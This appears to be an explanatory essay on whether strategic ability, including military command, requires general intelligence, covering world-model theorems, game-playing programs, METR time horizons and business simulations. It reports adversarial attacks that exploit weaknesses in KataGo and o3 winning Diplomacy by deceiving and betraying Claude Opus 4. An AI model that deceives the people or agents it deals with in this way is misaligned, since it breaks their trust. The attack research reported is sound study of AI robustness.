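| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An observer who doesn't know *P* can offer the drone the choice for every *k* from 0 to 10 and note where it switches. A drone with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at 7, because it needs at least 90% of the best available chance, and the wrong choice would give it only 54% at 6 and 62% at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The observer doesn't need to look inside the drone or know how it was trained.

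More attempts give a finer estimate, and a more reliable agent switches closer to the right place. Theorem 1 combines the two effects. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2 × *P* × (1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1) × (1 − *d*)) ].

For an action that succeeds half the time, this gives:

| Depth of goals (*n*) | Failure rate (*d*) | Largest error when *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
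| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The estimate is poor for goals of depth 11, where it could fall anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74, but at depth 101 it must fall between 0.43 and 0.57. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of what the best agent would, but its choices at depth 101 still reveal slightly more than a reliable agent's choices at depth 11. Even agents that usually fail therefore need knowledge to pursue long goals.

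The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of leading to disaster, an agent with *n* = 101 and *d* = 0.1 can be wrong by 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the disaster as impossible. In war, an enemy would look for these neglected cases.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore seems to work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes, at least in small environments.

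Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would choose a direct route over a coastal one whether their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's choices, however good the agent is. This fits the distinction between lethal and operational autonomy. A drone that decides only whether to shoot back now may need no model of its surroundings, while one that must keep itself supplied for a month probably needs one.

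### How far this is from general intelligence

Richens and colleagues use "general" to mean able to pursue many goals in one environment, which may be a single game. An agent that meets their conditions in a world of 20 states needs to know only how those 20 states behave. The theorem does not cover an agent with only one goal, which might succeed by following a fixed routine. It shows that an agent's choices contain the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

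The assumptions fit war badly. If the enemy notices the drones' favourite route and moves guns there, *P* might fall from 0.7 to 0.2, and everything the drone learned about that route is out of date. The drone cannot see the enemy's intentions, so counting them as part of the state to keep the probabilities fixed would mean that it no longer observes the whole state. An enemy who builds a new weapon also adds states that were not on the list. Finally, many losses in war are irreversible, but the proof depends on the drone returning to the depot and trying again, which it cannot do if it has sunk in the river.

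An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt comes closer to the problem of a changing enemy. It shows that agents that stay competent when their environment changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose that enemy guns and enemy trucks always appear on the same road. A drone can plan around both without having learned whether the guns follow the trucks or the trucks follow the guns. But if the enemy moves the guns for some other reason, the drone must have learned which follows which to predict whether the trucks will move too.

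### Chance, hidden states and memory

Three papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin whenever it faced two incompatible goals would always have at least half of the best available chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also increases the largest possible error in the estimate, from 0.07 to 0.12 at depth 101 with *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1.

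Cifuentes then showed that the result survives when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no deadline. The agent only needs to know which outcome is likelier when it makes its first choice. After that it can wander at random and will eventually complete all its attempts, perhaps without noticing. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, as slow commanders are. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

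In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) treats hidden states in a way that better fits a commander's position, by having the agent bet on what it will observe. His result also requires the agent to do well only on average. For example, drones' cameras might show the same empty road on two evenings. On the first, a convoy has been waiting out of sight since noon, and there is an 80% chance that trucks will cross that night. On the second, the convoy has already crossed, and the chance is 20%. An agent that remembers the afternoon can bet correctly 80% of the time on both evenings. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it will average 50%, which is 37.5% below the best possible rate. To keep its losses on such bets low, an agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

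Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved something similar for an agent that enters one of several possible environments without being told which. If two environments require incompatible actions at the same point, a nearly optimal agent must have some memory that distinguishes them. This resembles facing an enemy whose doctrine has to be inferred from its conduct. However, the hidden environment stays fixed for the whole episode, so the theorem doesn't cover an enemy that changes doctrine partway through.

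Nayebi emphasises that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks it has to do well. A theorem of this kind cannot show that an agent must make a distinction that no task tests, so none of these results proves that strategy needs general intelligence. They show that doing a broad set of tasks well requires broad knowledge, but someone still has to show that the tasks of war are broad.

The theorems do strengthen the argument for anyone who already accepts that point. A system that can hold a city for months has probably learned a good deal about how the people there behave, and training it only to react would not have prevented this. Richens and colleagues similarly think that training an agent to be widely capable in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The same theorems imply that the submarine-hunting fleet needs a much narrower model.

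### Hard to compute is not the same as AI-complete

Proofs in complexity theory show that some strategic problems require a lot of computation, not that they require general ability. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an *n* × *n* board, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that any method for deciding who can force a win from every position takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. This rules out a fast method for the problem, which no one has yet done for NP-complete problems.

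Planning for a team is also hard when the members see different things and cannot freely share them. Suppose two drones are out of radio contact, and each has two possible actions and two possible observations at every step. Each drone's plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far. Over three steps, that takes seven choices, so each drone has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. Over five steps there are about two billion, and over ten steps about 10³⁰⁸. Clever methods can skip many of these, but in 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method for finding the best joint plan is fast in every case, even for two agents.

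These theorems concern the worst cases, and people don't solve the worst cases either. This issue came up in a 2007 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *AI-completeness* that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had yet proved anything to be AI-complete. He suggested one candidate, the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. He acknowledged that no program can do this for every sentence. In a reply under the same title, joeshipman (2007) objected that the problem looked AI-hard but could be AI-complete only if people can compute things that no computer can.

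The same objection applies to chess on giant boards and to finding the best joint plan for two drones. An AI-complete problem has to be one that people can solve, and nobody can solve these problems in general. A machine with general intelligence would face the same exponential growth as a narrow one, so the growth is no evidence that strategy requires general intelligence.

People and machines do not always need the best plan. Two officers who lose radio contact can rely on a meeting point and time they agreed on beforehand. This is seldom the best of 10³⁰⁸ plans, but it often works. Delivery companies similarly use software to plan routes every day, even though the driver's question about forty towns is an instance of an NP-complete problem. The software finds good routes for the towns where customers actually live, and it does not need general intelligence to do so.

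## Did machines that mastered strategy games need general intelligence?

Strategy games offer a more direct test than theorems, because researchers once predicted that only a general mind could play them well and then built machines that do. Every game here is a closed domain, with fixed rules and a fixed way to win. But since the 1990s, machines have mastered games that are increasingly like war, some with hidden forces, real-time campaigns or allies who break promises.

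### What people expected of chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered whether there might be a method that was very effective but nothing like human thought, as the wheel is nothing like the leg, and saw no sign of one. Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that people had long treated skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence.

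In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever beat everyone, because a program that could do so would be one "of general intelligence". Such a program might refuse to play because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to a chessboard. He called this a speculation and said he might change his mind. Davis reprints the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

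This is the same as the third premise of the 2013 argument, except that it is about chess instead of war and includes a reason, which the 2013 comment lacked.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, as Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*. It won mainly by search, which means trying each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. A chess program can't follow every line to the end, because Ensmenger's figures of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game give about 10¹³³ possible lines. It therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with a formula that weighs factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the king.

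It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Suppose the opponent's best reply to move A leaves a score of +1. If the program finds one reply to move B that leaves −2, B is already worse than A, so the program can drop it without looking at the other replies. Deep Blue combined such shortcuts with special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had not foreseen this approach. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review in February 1996, he acknowledged that he had not expected brute force to bring machines level with people. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Davis pointed out that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would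 ever stand on a white one.

Chess, like war, involves a thinking opponent and rewards looking ahead. But chess players see the whole board, take turns and know every legal move.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter changed his mind before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. In the 1996 article, written after Deep Blue had won a single game in a match it lost, he said that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised it didn't. He said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports that he later responded to Deep Blue's chess with "so what?", because its play explained nothing about how Kasparov understands a board.

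Critics use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, anticipated this in 1950. Ensmenger quotes his prediction that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Critics object that people who say war needs general intelligence, though games never did, may be doing the same thing. On this view, once a machine can command an army, they will say that war never needed it either.

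In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it could not talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected many commentators' argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly", without understanding. Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, has to build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as, presumably, the firing of a neuron.

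The claim about AI-completeness concerns this narrowness. Deep Blue plainly could not do most of the cognitive tasks that people can, so Hofstadter's prediction was false whether or not its chess playing counts as thinking.

Hofstadter had thought about minds for years and was wrong about what chess requires, which should also lower confidence in the 2013 commenter's "almost certainly". Anyone who thinks war is different can avoid being accused of changing the criterion later by saying beforehand which feature of war makes the difference. The philosopher John Searle did this in the 1996 article when he called chess mathematically trivial because the players have perfect information, and said it was "not like football or war."

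### Learning from self-play

Go defeated Deep Blue's method, because it has far more legal moves than chess and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions in 2016 after learning partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with no human examples, a progression that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. AlphaZero's training repeats a cycle:

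1. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search explores lines of play, spending most of its effort on the moves that the network favours and those that turn out well.
3. The program plays the move the search prefers, against itself, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the search's choice and its forecast is closer to the actual result.

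Suppose the network gives a move a 20% chance of being best, but after looking ahead, the search uses 60% of its computation on that move. Training pushes the network's estimate from 20% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaZero could judge a position whose benefits were dozens of moves away, although no one had told it what to look for. Strategy needs that kind of judgement. But the search relied on exact knowledge of the rules, and nothing on the board was hidden. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so the method was more general than any network it produced.

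### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

Poker tests Searle's distinction, because players cannot see each other's cards. A good player must also be hard to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each will lose overall to an opponent who always plays paper, because paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. An opponent cannot exploit someone who chooses randomly, playing each a third of the time. When both players do this, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

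In 2017 the program Libratus beat champions at two-player poker, using very large "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Two years later its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables. Pluribus practised against copies of itself and kept a running total of regret for each choice, meaning how much more it would have won by making that choice instead. It then made each choice in proportion to its total. If the totals were 30 for raising, 10 for calling and 0 for folding, it would next raise 75% of the time and call 25%. In real games it refined the rough strategy it had learned in practice by searching a few moves ahead.

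Bluffing emerged from these calculations without any theory of psychology, because betting on a weak hand pays if opponents fold often enough. Pluribus showed that a narrow program could handle deception and several opponents at once, but it didn't have to deal with alliances or much hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands, and that the most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows.

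Stratego involves far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a piece's rank stays secret until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned the game by self-play, without search. Training penalised it for straying too far from a periodically updated reference strategy. This kept it from cycling endlessly through strategies, as a learner can in rock-paper-scissors. ForkLog, a news site, reported that DeepNash won 97% of games against other programs and 84% against strong human players online.

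DeepNash could bluff and would sometimes give up material to keep a piece's identity secret, as Guinness describes in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes most of DeepNash's losses against one older program to a gamble in which that program attacked aggressively with a high-ranking piece early in the game. The gamble usually fails, but even a perfect equilibrium strategy might occasionally lose to it.

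The best human Stratego players remained ahead until Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. One of its networks predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from these predictions, plays out its candidate moves under each, and shifts towards the moves that do best. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly, but he evidently didn't find a reliable one.

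Hidden information therefore does not in itself require general intelligence, and Searle's reason for setting war apart from chess no longer holds. Stratego, however, leaves out the harder part of the staff officer's problem at the river. Ataraxos has to account for a vast number of possibilities, but the rules list every kind of piece in advance. In war, an enemy can do something nobody has listed, such as moving supplies in a fishing boat.

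### Long games in real time

In 2019, programs reached the top levels of play in two video games in which both sides act at once, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build an economy and use it to raise an army. It ranked above 99.8% of the game's active players, though not above all the best professionals.

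OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both needed a good deal of help. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) recounts that OpenAI Five's engineers designed rewards for useful steps along the way and had it practise against both current and older versions of itself. OpenAI also restricted its matches to 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, then trained in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others.

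Straka and colleagues used far fewer resources to train a program to play Generals.io. In this game, two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, moving every half-second, and try to capture each other's hidden base. Territory produces troops, so a player has to decide when to expand and when to keep troops at home. The program learned from self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. At first it almost never found the enemy base by chance, so the researchers started the bases close together and moved them apart as it improved. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. Over two months the program topped the public rankings every week, and by September 2026 it had beaten the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

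The researchers also looked inside the network and found a component that seemed to track the enemy base's location. After the two sides had met but before the base came into view, this component's attention was centred on the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Something like this is to be expected from the theorems about world models. But this network models only a small grid, and with 15 million parameters it is tiny compared with a modern language model.

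These games added economies, scouting and time pressure, which make up a fair amount of what a commander deals with. They included only what their designers programmed, which left out bad weather, civilians and any doubt about what counts as winning. Specialised systems can also succeed in physical contests. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes Ace, the first robot to beat elite players at a competitive physical sport.

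### When the players can talk

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. A program cannot master the game through self-play alone, because its copies can settle on habits of cooperation that no human ally would recognise.

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, joined a planner to a language model. The planner predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far, then looked for orders that worked well against those predictions while staying fairly close to how people play. The language model then wrote messages that matched the plan. If the plan was for a French army to enter Belgium with English help, for example, the language model would propose that to England. Filters removed messages that made no sense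 or revealed too much. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its opponents and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

Of all these systems, Cicero gives the most support to the claim that strategy needs general intelligence. Winning depended on talking to people, so its builders needed a component trained on a wide range of human writing. But the support is limited because the language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and could not have planned a campaign or done most other cognitive work. It also had to discuss only the game, whereas a real ally might ask about grain prices or the treatment of prisoners, and might offer something the game doesn't include.

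### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Hofstadter's prediction was about a program that can beat anyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that the leading Go programs could not beat every opponent, even though no human champion could beat them in normal play.

They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. In training, the adversary played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, which it used to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. It could not see inside the network, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

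The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count for a player if enemy stones remain in it. KataGo would pass too early, and the adversary would then pass as well and win on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Once KataGo had a hard-coded rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

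Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

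Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so professionals would too. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

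In 1996, Davis agreed that Deep Blue had refuted Hofstadter's prediction, but he thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper, because Kasparov won the first match by looking beyond the game itself to work out where the machine was weak. That ability was soon not enough to beat a better chess machine, but it was still enough to beat the Go programs decades later.

### Repairs that did not last

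KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with dangerous rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, and its win rate recovered to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced the type of network that Go programs normally use, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, the type behind language models. They then trained new attackers against each version. Most of the successful ones relied on rings, including every attacker in this table:

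| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then kept it from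 taking them back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

They suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges. AlphaStar's league and the methods used for the poker and Stratego programs might work better, though nobody has shown this for Go. Playing 20 games against a Stratego champion is a much weaker test than spending thousands of processor-days searching for a flaw.

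A human beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo trained on a great many examples and still misjudged rings of a slightly different shape. A system with general intelligence could presumably understand the explanation too, which is evidence that general intelligence helps a system fix its weaknesses. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI that plays Nim, a children's matchstick game. Simple arithmetic gives the correct move in every position, but learning from patterns is not enough to master the game.

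In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which favoured the machines. Each new defender soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. A program that kept training during a long contest might therefore stay ahead of an opponent who could not find new tricks quickly. But KataGo did not train during its games, and people organised every fix to its weaknesses.

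### Strength and robustness on a closed board

Strategic ability doesn't always require general intelligence. In a closed domain, a machine without it can plan many moves ahead, bluff, manage an economy and defeat the best human strategists. The Go results show that such a machine can still be vulnerable to an opponent who looks for a flaw.

But they don't show that robustness takes general intelligence, because some narrow programs are extremely robust. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, and their program cannot lose from the starting position. In 2015 Michael Bowling's team computed a strategy for a simple form of two-player poker so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play against it would not be enough to show a reliable profit. Both games were small enough for computers to work through thoroughly. Go is too large for that, so its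 programs depend on learned judgement that can be badly wrong in some positions.

People are not robust at Go by this standard either, since a good program beats anyone in nearly every game. But a weak player can learn a trick that beats KataGo, whereas beating a professional by ordinary play takes extraordinary skill.

War is larger than these games, but the more important difference is that programs have no exact copy of it to train in. AlphaZero, Pluribus, the Stratego programs and the Generals.io program learned their strategy by self-play in an exact copy of the game, and Straka and colleagues' simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their hopes to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Engineers could build a simulator of the river crossing with trucks, guns and drones, and self-play in it would probably produce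 excellent tactics against trucks, but the simulator would include the fishing boats only if someone had already thought of them.

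## How well do general-purpose models plan and compete today?

Unlike the game-playing programs, general-purpose models can attempt almost any cognitive task, so they allow the opposite test of whether a machine with that breadth can also plan and compete over many steps. They have improved very quickly on long tasks, but their record is weaker in contests and in work without a clear measure of success.

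### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
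2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

For example, a hypothetical model might succeed at 90% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 10% of fifty-hour tasks. Its horizon is ten hours at a 50% success rate, but only between three and four hours for anyone who needs 80%.

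The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

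Time horizons for individual models are rough estimates. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

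### Why a long horizon is weak evidence about strategy

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model could run the river fleet alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Twenty-seven hours is also much less work than a campaign requires. A staff of fifty working ten-hour days for six months puts in about 90,000 hours. Much of that work divides into shorter jobs, but the plan that connects them does not, because where the fuel goes in the first week limits what the fleet can attack in the tenth.

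A model can meet the 50% threshold and still fail some tasks every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That averages out to half when tasks are chosen at random, but an enemy who learned which kinds of task the model always fails could keep creating them.

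METR's tasks have no enemy, and they come with full instructions and a test that a computer can run, such as checking whether a program gives the right output. METR might ask a model to write software that divides fuel among eight airstrips and passes certain checks, but not to keep a fleet supplied through March. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

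In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons and employees may have set some tasks that nobody could do. But the gap is real, since OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

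### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, puts a model into a small, unfamiliar turn-based game without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to try actions to learn what they do, infer what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. Richens and colleagues had proved that an agent good at enough long-term goals must have a model of its surroundings, and Astra's notes contained part of its model.

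Its score depended heavily on the harness, meaning the software around a model that passes it information and stores its notes. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results for newer models, which show the same pattern:

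| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not given |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the software adapter. This understates the model's contribution, because the adapter gives it a better memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle. Keeping its reasoning helped an older model too. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the official harness discarded its private reasoning after each action. When it could keep that reasoning, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth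 as much text.

A large part of what looked like poor planning was therefore poor memory, and engineers can fix much of that without changing the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results are also evidence that machines can work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation, at least a small one. But these games have no opponent, and players can learn the rules by trial and error, which few strategists can do in a war.

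Learning over many games may be harder than learning within one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game through experience. The models available at the time struggled to improve. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so this result may be out of date.

### Opponents, allies and very long games

In direct contests, general-purpose models have been much weaker than narrow programs built for the same task. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight such general-purpose models and did not let them use chess software. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. Another model was eliminated in the first round because it kept attempting illegal moves. The models played far worse than Deep Blue, although they could explain checkmate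 at length and it could not.

A model that writes good software can make up for this by running or training a chess program. It could do the same for any part of a campaign that engineers can simulate accurately, such as scheduling fuel deliveries. No equivalent program exists for the campaign as a whole.

The game Diplomacy suits language models better because much of it is conversation. When the media company Every had models play each other in 2025, o3 won most often, largely through deception. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to leave an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed Opus. o3's win showed some strategic skill, but Opus had accepted an impossible offer that it could have checked against the rules. No people played, so the games don't show how o3 would have done against a good human player. Meta's Cicero, a much smaller system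 with a planner built for the game, had done well against people three years earlier.

In long video games, a model's plan can go wrong even without a clever opponent. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes the model's progress through Pokémon Blue, a children's adventure game that takes most people a few dozen hours. An independent developer built a harness that gave the model information about the map. The model's first complete run took 813 hours, and a second, with an improved harness, took about half as long. At one point the model spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game. Once a false belief like this got into its notes and list of goals, the model kept rereading it and acting on it. Better memory can make this kind of error worse because it also preserves mistakes.

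### Running a business

Business is an open domain in which competitors, suppliers and customers may try to take advantage of a manager. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model began with $500, paid a small daily fee, and had to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried.

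Results varied widely around that average, and in its worst run the same model sold nothing. Collapses tended to start with a small mistake, such as wrongly assuming that a delivery had arrived, and the model never recovered. One model decided that its business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. These failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so limited memory does not fully explain them.

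A later version of the test lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. It made a profit, but far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would make.

Real customers were harder to handle. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because almost all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

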